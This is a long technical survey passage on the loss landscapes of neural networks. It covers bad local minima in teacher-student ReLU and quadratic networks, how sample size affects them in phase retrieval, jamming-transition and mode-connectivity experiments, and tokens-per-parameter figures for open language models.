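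The proof for three neurons encloses the candidate point in a box whose sides are each 1/50,000 from the centre. A computer calculation shows that the loss curves upwards everywhere in the box, and that the gradient at the centre is about 2,000 times too small for the minimum to lie outside it. The loss cannot be zero in the box, because the teacher's output has a kink where its 0° neuron switches on, and no student neuron switches there. The proof assistant Lean checked the calculation.

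For wider students, Zimmermann and colleagues split the neuron at 65.4° into as many copies as they need. Near its boundary the student's output is too high on average, so moving the copies apart raises the loss, and the point remains a local minimum. Splitting either of the other two neurons would produce a saddle, because there the output is too low. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem by Safran and colleagues, which guarantees a saddle for at least one neuron, not for all of them. (Their theorem also assumes teacher vectors at right angles, which these are not.)

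With exactly three student neurons, the minimum is strict and lies in a bad basin. With four or more, the idle-neuron argument of Venturi and colleagues gives a path out that never raises the loss, because one copy at 65.4° can take over all the strength of another. A single extra neuron therefore turns the basin into a flat region, where gradient descent may still stop.

The theorem does not address how often training would end there. In the construction for a student with 100 neurons, one neuron points at 190.1°, one at 319.9° and the other 98 at 65.4°. Random initialisation does not align neurons like this, although training can. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that with two inputs, any critical point where all output weights are positive has at most 2k distinct neuron directions. A 100-neuron student that stalls at such a point while learning from this teacher therefore behaves like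 a network with at most six neurons. Mean-field theory suggests that these traps matter less in the limit of infinite width, if the initial neurons cover all directions and training converges.

For this model, the third reading of the conjecture is false if "benign" means there are no bad local minima. The experiments support it if "benign" means gradient descent usually succeeds, provided the student has enough extra neurons for the given teacher.

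### Removing the traps with a skip connection

Zimmermann and colleagues show that a small change to the network can do what extra width cannot. They add a linear skip connection, which feeds the inputs directly to the output with trainable weights b:

f(x) = b·x + Σ a_i ReLU(w_i·x).

By the identity for ReLU, each neuron is the sum of an absolute-value part and a linear part. Gaussian inputs x and −x are equally likely, so errors in the two parts do not interact, and the population loss splits into

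(loss of the absolute-value parts) + ½|b − b*|²,

where b* is the skip vector that makes the linear parts match. Training can set b = b* without affecting the first term. After that only the absolute-value parts matter, and they are the same for w and −w. A neuron that points the wrong way is then as good as one that points the right way. In the example with three neurons, the student's neurons are only 5 to 10 degrees away from the correct lines.

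The theorem covers teachers with positive output weights whose neuron directions all lie in one plane, and students with at least as many neurons as the teacher. Both networks may have a skip connection. Under these conditions, the student fits the teacher exactly at every local minimum where the student's output weights are zero or positive.

For students wider than the teacher, the proof is by contradiction. At a bad minimum, each student neuron would have to lie on a separate line through the origin, with a teacher line in every gap between neighbouring student lines. That is impossible if there are more student lines than teacher lines. At equal width such an arrangement is possible, so Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction in which the loss curves downwards. They found the argument for this step with AI-assisted proof search and checked it in Lean. They report repeatedly trying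 and failing to turn it into a readable conventional proof.

The 17 teacher neurons in the experiments by Huang and colleagues do not lie in a plane, so the theorem does not apply to them. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that this restriction is unnecessary. If they are right, a skip connection would eliminate all the wrong-way minima in that model, including those that remain when extra neurons are added. Repeating the 10,000 runs with a skip connection would be a simple test, although slow convergence could still make some runs look stuck.

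The skip theorem partly extends to large finite samples. For any radius, if the inputs represent the Gaussian distribution closely enough, every minimum that is the lowest point within that radius fits all the examples exactly. Bad minima that are lowest only within a smaller radius may still exist.

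## Learning a single neuron or a quadratic target from a growing sample

The experiments with wide students used the population loss, which nobody can train on directly. Their results matter in practice only if a large finite sample gives a similar landscape. For some small models, theorists can prove this and estimate how many examples are needed. In these cases, more data removes bad minima even though the examples already outnumber the parameters.

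### When the two landscapes match

If the training loss and the population loss are close in value everywhere, any extra basin in the training loss must be shallow, but gradient descent can still stop there. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 sin(100θ) to the loss θ² changes its value by at most 0.001. But it changes the slope by up to 0.1 and the curvature by up to 10, which is enough to create a bad minimum near θ = 0.038.

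To exclude such ripples, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, compare gradients and curvatures as well as values. Let F_n be the training loss and R the population loss. They prove that if n is at least Cp log p, then with high probability

|∇F_n(θ) − ∇R(θ)| ≤ τ √(Cp log n / n)

for every θ in a ball of fixed radius. Here C is a constant, and τ reflects how much the gradient varies between examples. The matrices of second derivatives satisfy a similar bound. The theorem requires that single examples rarely have extreme gradients or curvatures, and that the curvature changes smoothly with the parameters. ReLU networks fail the last condition because of their kinks.

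Comparing the minima also requires R to be what Mei and colleagues call "strongly Morse". This means that wherever the gradient of R is no larger than some ε, the curvature in every principal direction is at least η in absolute value.

1. Choose n large enough that the two gradients differ by at most ε/2 and the curvatures by at most η/2.
2. Where the gradient of R exceeds ε, the gradient of F_n cannot be zero, so the sample creates no critical points there.
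3. Everywhere else, the curvatures of F_n have the same signs as those of R. The critical points of the two losses pair off, minima with minima and saddles with saddles.

Ignoring constants, p log p is about 7,000 examples for a model with 1,000 parameters and 14 million for one with a million. The required n also grows as 1/η² when η is small, so flatter critical points need more data. The pairing applies to bad minima too, so more data determines their positions more precisely but does not remove them.

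### One sigmoid neuron with random labels

Mei and colleagues apply this method to a single sigmoid neuron trained with the squared loss, the model for which Auer and colleagues constructed exponentially many minima. Each label is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is the output of a neuron with weights θ₀. This makes the labels noisy, so no weights fit a large sample exactly. But the training loss still has only one local minimum in the ball when there are at least Cd log d examples. Gradient descent converges to this minimum exponentially fast if it starts within a certain distance of θ₀, and the rate doesn't depend on n or d.

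The two results are compatible because Auer and colleagues handpicked their examples. Mei and colleagues assume that the inputs vary in every direction, that extreme inputs are rare and that the labels come from a neuron plus noise. Under these assumptions the population loss has a single minimum, and so does the loss on a large enough sample.

They prove similar results for fitting a linear model when some labels have large errors. A standard remedy is a loss that levels off for large errors, which makes the problem non-convex. If the noise is symmetric and meets mild conditions, the loss again has only one minimum with Cd log d examples.

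### The gap for flat minima

A student wider than its teacher violates the strongly Morse condition, because its global minima form continuous sets along which the curvature is zero. Suppose a student with two quadratic neurons learns from a teacher with one. The first student neuron matches the teacher, and the second has a small weight s in an unrelated direction u. The second neuron adds s²(u·x)² to the output, so the population loss grows as s⁴, and its curvature at s = 0 is zero.

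Sampling noise can easily change the shape of such a flat region. Noisy labels add a term proportional to s², whose coefficient is typically of order 1/√n and can be negative. When it is negative, s = 0 becomes a small bump with a dip on either side. The two dips are equally deep in this example, but in a less symmetric network one could be a bad minimum. For example, the loss s⁴ − 0.02s² + 0.001s has minima near s = −0.11 and s = 0.08, and the loss at the second is higher by about 0.0002. The dips in the quadratic example have a depth of order 1/n, so they become harmless as the sample grows, even if their number never falls to zero.

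Li, Tang and Wakin (2019) close part of the gap in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*. They allow zero curvature at a saddle if the loss curves clearly downwards in at least one other direction. The minima of the empirical and population losses still correspond one to one, provided the loss curves upwards in every direction at each minimum.

Even students no wider than their teacher can violate this condition. With m quadratic neurons and fixed output weights, rotating the neurons among themselves leaves the output unchanged, so every minimum has flat directions if m is at least 2. Li, Tang and Wakin remove this flatness by treating all rotated versions as one point. Their result, for the closely related problem of recovering a matrix of rank k from random linear measurements, covers students with between k/2 and k columns. It does not cover wider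 students, because their spare columns create flat directions that remain after the rotations are removed.

### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval is the task of recovering a vector w* from the values (x_i·w*)² for known vectors x_i. It arises in imaging because detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. *Phase Retrieval* (2022) explains that the task is equivalent to training a single quadratic neuron, so p = d. The squared values don't determine the sign of w*, so both w* and −w* count as solutions.

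For Gaussian inputs and |w*| = 1, the population loss is

R(w) = |wwᵀ − w*w*ᵀ|² + ½(|w|² − 1)²,

where the first term is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The solutions ±w* have zero loss. The origin is a local maximum with loss 3/2. The only other critical points are the vectors of length 1/√3 at right angles to w*, with loss 4/3. At each of them the loss curves downwards towards ±w*, so they are saddles, and the population loss has no bad minima.

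*A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2016) proves that, for vectors with complex entries, the training loss also has no bad minima if n is at least Cd log³ d. In an experiment with d = 100 and about 2,300 measurements, gradient descent found the solution from all 100 random starts. The constant C is unknown, but with C = 1 the theorem would require about 9,800 measurements.

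The logarithms come partly from the choice of loss. The loss contains the fourth power of x_i·w*, so a few unusually large measurements can dominate the average. Dividing each example's error by a + (x_i·w*)², for some positive a, limits their influence. In *From Zero to Hero*, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) cite proofs that a constant multiple of d examples is enough with suitably modified losses.

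### Where gradient descent gets stuck, and how it escapes

Gradient descent needs fewer examples than these proofs require. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) trained the model with the original loss while keeping the length of w fixed. With d = 16,384, runs with n = 6d got stuck, some runs with n = 12d got stuck while others reached zero loss, and runs with n = 18d reached zero loss.

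They also shuffled the labels, so that there was no target to learn. The loss then settled at a positive value. With the correct labels, it first approached the same value and, if n/d was large enough, later dropped to zero. Training therefore seems to begin by fitting the individual examples much as it would fit meaningless labels.

*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026), a later study of the modified loss, supports this interpretation. At the minima where training stops, the outputs match the labels closely, even though w can be at right angles to w*. With only a few examples per coordinate, a vector unrelated to w* can fit the particular sample. Each new example makes this harder, which is why more data removes these minima.

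As n/d increases, the traps turn into saddles. The lowest curvature at a trap becomes negative, and the direction in which the loss curves downwards points partly along w*, which opens a way out towards the solution. Random-matrix theorists call this change a BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Using an approximate method from statistical physics, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues predict that it happens at n ≈ 13.8d, but in simulations with up to 8,192 inputs, most runs succeeded before n reached about 7d.

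### Curvature at the starting point

Bonnaire and colleagues explain much of this discrepancy by following the curvature during training. For the original loss, write y = x·w* and ŷ = x·w. The second derivative of one example's loss with respect to ŷ is

12ŷ² − 4y².

At a random start, ŷ and y are almost unrelated. The examples with large y², whose inputs point most strongly along ±w*, then contribute negative curvature. If w and w* have length 1 and data are unlimited, the curvature along the sphere of possible w is −8 towards w* and 0 in the other directions. A finite sample spreads those zeros over a range of positive and negative values, so the direction of w* stands out only if n/d is large enough.

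For the modified loss with a = 1, Bonnaire and colleagues calculate that this happens at n = 1.13d, while the traps turn into saddles only at 6.55d. Between these values, the landscape points towards the solution at the start of training and away from it at the end. The formula above suggests that this is because fitting the sample destroys the useful negative curvature. If an example has y = 2 and initially ŷ = 0.5, its second derivative starts at −13 and rises to 32 once training has fitted it with ŷ = 2.

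Whether training escapes in time depends on d. The initial overlap between w and w* is about 1/√d and grows exponentially while the curvature is favourable, so it takes a time proportional to log d to become substantial. In the limit of infinite d, training always reaches a trap first. But log d is only about 1.8 times as large for a million inputs as for 2,048, so the early curvature can help even in very large problems. In one run with 2,048 inputs and n = 3.1d, training found the solution, although the traps would still have been stable at that ratio.

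This matters when the network grows in proportion to the data. At a fixed ratio of, say, three examples per parameter, success should slowly become rarer as both grow. A small experiment can therefore overestimate how often the same ratio would lead to success at a larger scale.

### Counting the remaining minima

*Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models* (Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli, 2019) gives a rigorous formula for the average number of critical points of a one-neuron loss when n and d grow in proportion. It uses the Kac-Rice method, which integrates the probability density of a zero gradient over all parameter settings, weighted by the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. The average has the form e^(dΣ), so it grows exponentially with d if Σ is positive. If Σ is negative, there are almost certainly no critical points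 when d is large.

Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli simplified the formula enough to compute an upper bound on Σ for the minima in phase retrieval. They used a = 0.01 and counted minima at right angles to w*, where a random start lies when d is large. The bound falls below zero at n ≈ 7.49d. At n = 6.5d it is still about 0.007, so the average number of minima could be as high as about 36 for d = 512 and e⁷⁰ for d = 10,000.

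Most of these apparent minima are saddles with a single direction of downward curvature that the count misses. Checking for this direction shows that the minima with the highest loss become unstable at about 2.76d and those with the lowest at about 4.39d. Between 4.39d and 7.49d, the calculation therefore predicts many critical points that the count classes as minima but that all have a downward direction towards the solution.

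To test this, Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli ran gradient descent with d = 512, using at least 1,000 runs per setting. They held the overlap with w* at zero for the first 60,000 steps. This prevents the early curvature from helping training, and so imitates a much larger d. About half the runs succeeded when n was near 4d, close to where the most common type of minimum becomes unstable. The failed runs ended at losses that the theory predicts for common minima, not rare ones.

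The calculation is not a full proof. A few unusual datasets may also dominate the average. If one dataset in a million had a billion minima and the rest had none, the average would be 1,000. A negative Σ is therefore stronger evidence than a positive one.

The table puts the thresholds in order. The general limits in its first three rows are earlier results that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite.

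| Examples per input coordinate (n/d) | Loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | Below this, no method beats a random guess |
| 1 | any | Above this, exact recovery is possible with unlimited computing time |
| 1.13 | any | A specialised algorithm, approximate message passing, starts to succeed |
| 1.13 | modified, a = 1 | Curvature at a random start begins to point towards the solution |
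| 2.76 to 4.39 | modified, a = 0.01 | Minima turn into saddles, those with the highest loss first |
| about 4 | modified, a = 0.01 | Half the gradient descent runs succeed |
| 6.55 | modified, a = 1 | The traps that stop gradient descent turn into saddles |
| 7.49 | modified, a = 0.01 | The average count rules out minima at right angles to the solution |
| 13.8 | original | Approximate prediction for when the traps turn into saddles |
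| C log³ d | original | Sun, Qu and Wright prove that no bad minima exist |

The model has d parameters, so the examples outnumber the parameters at every threshold from 1.13 onwards. With 1,000 inputs and the modified loss with a = 0.01, a sample of 2,000 leaves traps that stop gradient descent, but a sample of 8,000 does not. This supports the conjecture for a fixed network, but only when the labels come from a target that the network can reproduce exactly.

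### What extra width changes

Martin and colleagues studied quadratic students and teachers with several neurons, using the population loss and fixed output weights. They proved that if the teacher has k ≤ d independent neurons and m is at least k, gradient descent with infinitely small steps recovers the teacher's function from almost every starting point.

A narrower student learns the teacher's m strongest directions and slightly overestimates their strengths. If the teacher's matrix has strengths 3, 2 and 1, a student with two neurons learns the first two directions with strengths 3.25 and 2.25. They also showed that, in the limit of large d, width k is still enough when k grows in proportion to d, at least if the teacher's neurons are equally long and at right angles to one another, and so are the student's initial neurons.

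Extra neurons slow down the final stage of training. When m = k < d, the loss falls at least as fast as a multiple of e^(−4μt), where μ is the teacher's smallest non-zero strength. When k is smaller than both m and d, the guarantee is only a multiple of 1/t², and experiments indicate that this is the true rate. The slowdown occurs because the spare weight s from the earlier example contributes a loss of order s⁴, so its gradient is of order s³. The weight then shrinks like 1/√t and the loss like 1/t². At this rate, reducing the loss by a further factor of 10,000 multiplies the total training time by about 100, whereas with exponential decay it adds the same amount of time however long training has already run.

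Martin and colleagues work with the population loss, so they do not derive a sample size. They cite a result by Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová for students with at least d neurons. If the teacher has one neuron, gradient descent finds a solution that predicts new examples perfectly once n exceeds 2d. A heuristic argument raises this threshold to (k + 1)d for a teacher with k neurons. A student with a single neuron needs several times as many examples under gradient descent with the original loss.

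For the single neuron, extra data removes the bad minima. The wide student has no bad minima at any sample size, by Du and Lee's theorem, but when there are too few examples it can fit every example and still compute the wrong function. For d = 100, the student has at least 10,000 weights, but just over 200 examples are enough to identify a one-neuron teacher.

### Noisy labels

The thresholds for phase retrieval are all for exact measurements. Under the squared loss, zero-mean noise that is independent of the inputs adds only a constant to the population loss, so it creates no bad minima there, but it makes the training loss fluctuate more around the population loss. The landscape of a single quadratic neuron should therefore still become benign, but only with more examples. For a wider student, the same fluctuations affect the loss around flat minima, where neither the theorem by Mei and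 colleagues nor the one by Li, Tang and Wakin applies.

Recent methods could help with this case. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli say their method also applies to models with random labels, such as logistic regression, but they calculate thresholds only for phase retrieval without noise. They report that Asgari, Montanari and Saeed extended the counting method in 2025 to targets that depend on several directions, and obtained sharp results for convex losses. That version counts saddles with few downward directions together with the minima. In phase retrieval such saddles persist at every finite n/d, so the combined count would not show when the bad minima disappear.

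## Experiments that vary the amount of data and the size of the network together

No theorem gives thresholds like those for phase retrieval when the network has hidden layers and the data are real images. Experimenters can look for such thresholds by choosing a number of parameters p and a number of examples n, training the network, and recording whether the loss reaches zero.

### Networks that jam like packed grains

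*The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) applies an idea from the physics of packed grains to neural networks. At low density, grains in a box can be arranged so that none press on each other, and the packing stores no energy. Above a critical density, some must press on each other, and the packing jams into a solid. In the analogy, the grains' positions correspond to the network's parameters and the energy to the loss. Two grains pressing on each other correspond to an example the network has not fitted, and the density corresponds to n/p, the number of training examples per parameter.

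Grains repel each other only on contact, so Geiger and colleagues chose a loss that also has a limited range, the squared hinge loss. For a label y of 1 or −1 and an output f, the loss on one example is

½ max(0, ½ − yf)².

The hinge loss is exactly zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least ½. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the weights keep changing for as long as training continues.

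The analogy leads to an argument about when training can get stuck. Suppose training has stopped at a point where u examples still miss the margin. The curvature of the loss there is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the gradients of the u outputs, and is never negative and is zero in at least p − u independent directions. The second comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves, and is negative in Cp independent directions, for some fraction C. If u is less than Cp, some direction belongs to both groups, and the loss curves downwards along it. A bad minimum therefore needs at least Cp unfitted examples, which is impossible when p exceeds n/C.

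For smooth tanh neurons, Geiger and colleagues measured C at about 0.43, so 2.3 parameters per example should be enough. For ReLU neurons, C is ½, but kinks in the loss can stabilise 21% to 25% of the directions, which raises the requirement to about four parameters per example.

This is much less than one neuron per example, but it has not been proved. The value of C comes from measurements at points reached by training and from an informal calculation for random data. At the bad minimum in the earlier example with three data points and softplus neurons, the second part of the curvature is not negative in any direction, so that minimum can exist at every width. The argument also fails if a layer is dead and most parameters no longer affect the output.

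### Where the boundary lies

Geiger and colleagues found the boundary by starting with a network large enough to fit all the examples and training successively narrower versions until one failed. With random inputs and random labels, the minimum number of parameters needed grew in proportion to the number of examples and hardly depended on depth. Networks with about 8,000 parameters reached zero loss when there were fewer than 2.8 examples per parameter and got stuck when there were more than 2.9, so they needed about 0.35 parameters per example.

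At the boundary, the number of examples that missed the margin jumped from zero to about 0.75p, or 6,000. But the loss rose gradually, and few of these examples were misclassified. A network slightly too small for its data therefore gets stuck at a low loss, as would be expected from Liu, Zhu and Belkin's conjecture.

Geiger and colleagues trained networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, after reducing each picture to ten numbers. The smallest successful network was considerably smaller than for random labels, and the difference seemed to widen as n grew. A companion paper, *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018), suggests that for images the required p may grow more slowly than n or even level off.

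A likely reason is that one random label doesn't help the network predict another, so its parameters have to fit every new example separately. With real labels, a network that has learned to recognise odd digits will often classify the next picture correctly without any change. If the required p did level off, a fixed network could fit an unlimited number of pictures, and the first reading of the conjecture would hold for such data.

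But this would require almost perfectly consistent labels. If 1% of the labels were random, a million examples would include 10,000 that the network could fit only by memorising them, and the required p would again grow roughly in proportion to n. MNIST has only 70,000 images, too few to show whether the required p keeps growing slowly or levels off.

The results are encouraging when the network grows with the data. Even with random labels, the number of parameters p only had to grow in proportion to the number of training examples n for the network to fit them, whereas the convergence proofs for ReLU networks require far faster growth. But network size also affects the error on new data. When Spigler and colleagues widened a network while keeping the MNIST sample fixed, the error on new images peaked at the boundary where the network could just fit the sample. Stopping training early removed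 the peak.

### The largest dataset a network can fit

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, ran a similar search with larger networks and up to 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. They trained each network on increasingly large random samples until it could no longer classify every example correctly, and tried three more random starts before recording a failure.

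With random labels, the largest sample the networks could fit again grew roughly in proportion to p, but it contained fewer examples than the networks had parameters. With the correct labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters, while fully connected networks did not. Both teams found that structured data are easier to fit, but they disagree about how many random labels a network can fit per parameter. Their networks, inputs and training schedules all differ. The number of classes probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Geiger and colleagues used only two, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found random labels harder to fit when there were fewer classes.

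On correctly labelled images, stochastic gradient descent fitted larger samples than full-batch gradient descent, but this advantage disappeared with random labels. At some sample sizes with correct labels, therefore, a network could fit all the data, but full-batch training ended without doing so, at a point that passed the team's tests for a minimum. This is unusually direct evidence that ordinary networks have bad minima that training can reach.

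### Low-loss paths between solutions

Other experiments compare the solutions that different training runs reach. In *Theory of Deep Learning II*, Liao and Poggio (2017) trained a convolutional network with 188,810 parameters on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Even full-batch gradient descent, which has no random noise to help it escape local minima, encountered none. They also added noise to the weights at several stages and let training continue. The network then reached a different solution, and the earlier the noise was added, the greater the difference. Averaging the weights of two similar networks gave a network with a similar error, whereas averaging two distant ones raised the error. Based on these results, they described the landscape as a collection of separate basins. They kept the number of training examples fixed, with nearly four parameters per example, so the experiment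 does not show what more data would do.

The loss can rise along a straight line between two trained networks even when it stays low along a curved path. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), teams led by Draxler and Garipov were the first to construct low-loss paths between independently trained networks at scale. Researchers call the existence of such paths mode connectivity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes from this work that the solutions found in practice are all connected.

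That conclusion is too general, according to the most relevant experiment for a growing dataset. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues, in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, trained thousands of networks and measured three things:

- The curvature of the training loss around each solution.
- How similar the outputs of separately trained networks are.
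- Whether a low-loss path joins two solutions. They trained a curve between the two networks to keep the loss low, then compared the training error at its worst point with the average at its ends.

The main experiments trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the network's width and also the batch size, since smaller batches make training noisier. Every combination was tested with six sample sizes, from 5,000 to 50,000 images.

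More data made separately trained networks more similar and improved their accuracy on new images. But it also increased the curvature of the loss and reduced the number of combinations of width and batch size that gave well-connected solutions. Greater width improved connectivity. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger training sets need larger networks to keep the landscape connected, which supports the second reading of the conjecture and counts against the first.

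Wrong labels also made connectivity worse but hardly affected the curvature. In a German-to-English translation task, transformers (the type of network behind language models) remained poorly connected even with 512 numbers to represent each word. Too much noise prevented training from reaching a low loss, but a suitable amount improved accuracy on well-connected landscapes.

However, minima can be good even when they are poorly connected. In one of the four regimes that Yang and colleagues describe, the training loss is close to zero and the curvature is low, but high barriers separate the solutions. All of these solutions are good, and gradient descent needs to reach only one. Failing to find a path between solutions is also weaker evidence than finding one, because a more winding path may exist.

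Theory likewise links connectivity to width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) cites a proof by Nguyen that if a deep network has one layer of n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of training examples, the parameter settings with a loss below any given level form a single connected set. The required width therefore grows with the data, as does the width that rules out bad basins. The paper's own experiments show that in wide enough networks, even the straight line between two solutions has almost no barrier after the scale of the outputs is adjusted. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) had earlier found almost no barrier between wide image networks on CIFAR-10 after reordering their neurons, while narrow ones stayed separated. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks, different optimisers can reach exact fits with a barrier between them.

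Low-loss paths may do little to help training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changes in curvature along such paths can confine noisy training to one region, even though the loss hardly changes.

### Recent measurements with growing samples

*Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization* (Kiselev and Grabovoy, 2026) measures how much one more training example changes the loss near a trained solution. The average squared change shrinks as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples, as the update rule in the first section implies. In a small transformer, measuring along a few directions of strong curvature was enough to estimate the change accurately. But the loss surface stabilizes just as quickly around a bad minimum as around a good one, so stability doesn't show that a landscape is benign.

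*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) shows that for linear classifiers with the squared loss, the sharpness of a solution is directly related to the largest class's share of the examples. An experiment that adds data should therefore keep the class proportions fixed. The rise in curvature that Yang and colleagues measured may have another cause. Under cross-entropy, curvature falls as a network assigns higher probability to its training labels, and it may assign them lower probability when it has more of them to fit.

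In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) counted how often students reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁸ and distinguished two kinds of failure. In an out-of-bounds minimum, a ReLU neuron's switching point has moved beyond all the data. In an interior minimum, every neuron's switching point is still within the data, but the student has converged to the wrong function.

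Unlimited Gaussian data cover the whole input space, so a neuron cannot move outside them. Sandbrink and colleagues analysed this case for students with two neurons and no biases, assuming that the output weights always take their best values. If the teacher's two output weights have the same sign, there are no bad minima. If the signs differ, some bad minima remain, and in these both student neurons match the same teacher neuron. In ordinary training on a finite sample, many students got stuck even when the signs were the same.

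The comparison changes both the training method and the amount of data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data. The training method matters, because success rates rose when the output weights learned faster and the hidden biases more slowly. More Gaussian data would also widen the range of the data only slightly. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.2, and the largest of a million is about 4.9. For bounded inputs such as pixels, more data may not help, as with the inactive neurons described earlier.

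### Bad minimum, slow training or too small a network

A high final loss has at least three possible explanations. The network may be in a bad minimum, it may still be improving very slowly, or it may be too small to do better. Adding data can make all three more likely. The following checks help to tell them apart:

| Check | Bad minimum | Slow training | Network too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train much longer | Loss stays the same | Loss falls | Loss stays the same |
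| Measure the gradient and the lowest curvature | Zero gradient, no downward curvature | Small gradient or slight downward curvature | Zero gradient, no downward curvature |
| Try other starts and optimisers on the same data | Some runs reach a lower loss | Longer runs reach a lower loss | No run does better |

Geiger and colleagues found that the boundary moved with training time, so some runs that seemed to have failed were only slow. The boundary also depended mildly on the optimiser and batch size. They take this dependence as a sign that networks beyond the boundary are in local minima, since a boundary set by what the networks can represent would not depend on how they were trained.

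Measurements at the end of training are harder to interpret. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues counted a point as a minimum if the gradient was small, the loss had not fallen for ten passes through the data and no curvature was below −0.01. But with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 10,000 steps to increase a small displacement by a factor of e along a direction with curvature −0.01. Geiger and colleagues trained a tanh network with 2,232 parameters on 11,000 random examples for 100 million steps, and six slightly negative curvatures remained, the lowest about −0.000004. That network would pass the curvature test, though it may not have been at a minimum.

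A loose limit on the gradient can also mislead. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, tested search methods on a linear network whose critical points are known. Accepting points with a squared gradient of up to 10⁻² badly misrepresented the landscape, while a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ gave the right picture. On non-linear networks, the methods often stopped where the gradient was not zero. For example, a method that minimises the slope of x + x³/3, which is 1 + x², stops at x = 0, although the function is still falling to the left. Frye and colleagues suspect that earlier numerical evidence against bad minima came partly from such points.

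Slow training is sometimes hard to distinguish from a minimum. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes channels in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while the output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions. The neurons' input weights become nearly equal, so their large outputs almost cancel. Training often entered such channels from standard random starts, and the final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima. One can recognise a channel by looking for a pair of neurons with large, opposite output weights and nearly equal input weights, and checking whether training is still changing only those neurons.

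Researchers can show that a network is large enough by training it on realisable labels, generated by a teacher no wider than the student. With real data, they can show it by finding a better solution in any other run on the same examples. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues came close to such a test by comparing optimisers, but they stopped adding data once a network failed to fit its sample. A test of the first reading would have to continue well past that point and compare each run's final loss with the lowest that any method reaches on the same data.

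## Language models trained on more tokens than they have parameters

Most of the networks in the previous sections had at most a few training examples per parameter, but language models have far more. During pretraining, they learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Each token is one training example, so n is the number of tokens.

### How far the data outnumber the parameters

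Token counts are available for several language models whose parameters anyone can download. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports them for the Llama models and OLMo-1B, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one for OLMo-2-1B. The Pythia figures come from *PolyPythias*, for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the models.

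| Model | Parameters (p) | Training tokens (n) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 260 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 300 billion | 730 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 3,000 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
| Pythia-14M | 14 million | 300 billion | 21,400 |

According to an influential 2022 estimate, training uses a fixed computing budget most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers use far more tokens per parameter than this because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality.

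A language model trained on more tokens than it has parameters cannot fit its data exactly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is zero only if the model is certain of every token, but many words can follow "she opened the". Even a perfect model therefore has a positive loss, the entropy of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) extrapolated the losses of small models to unlimited data and computing power and arrived at 1.89 to 1.96. Such a loss is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens.

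Memorising the text would also give zero training loss, since long passages rarely recur, but Llama-3-8B appears to have too few parameters to do this. If each training token carries 1.9 nats of information, or 2.7 bits, the text contains about 41 trillion bits. That is about 320 times the 0.13 trillion bits that eight billion 16-bit parameters can hold.

If training passes over the text only once, every batch is new, and the gradient on each batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. Pretraining then resembles the third reading of the conjecture, which assumes unlimited data, except that nobody knows whether the network is larger than its target requires. Theorems that need an exact fit do not apply. The fourth reading could still apply, because Liu, Zhu and Belkin intended their conjecture about the path of training for large models with equally large datasets.

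### Runs with different random seeds

A random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. If training often ended in bad minima of different heights, runs that differed only in their seed would end at different losses. This happened with student networks of the same width as their teacher.

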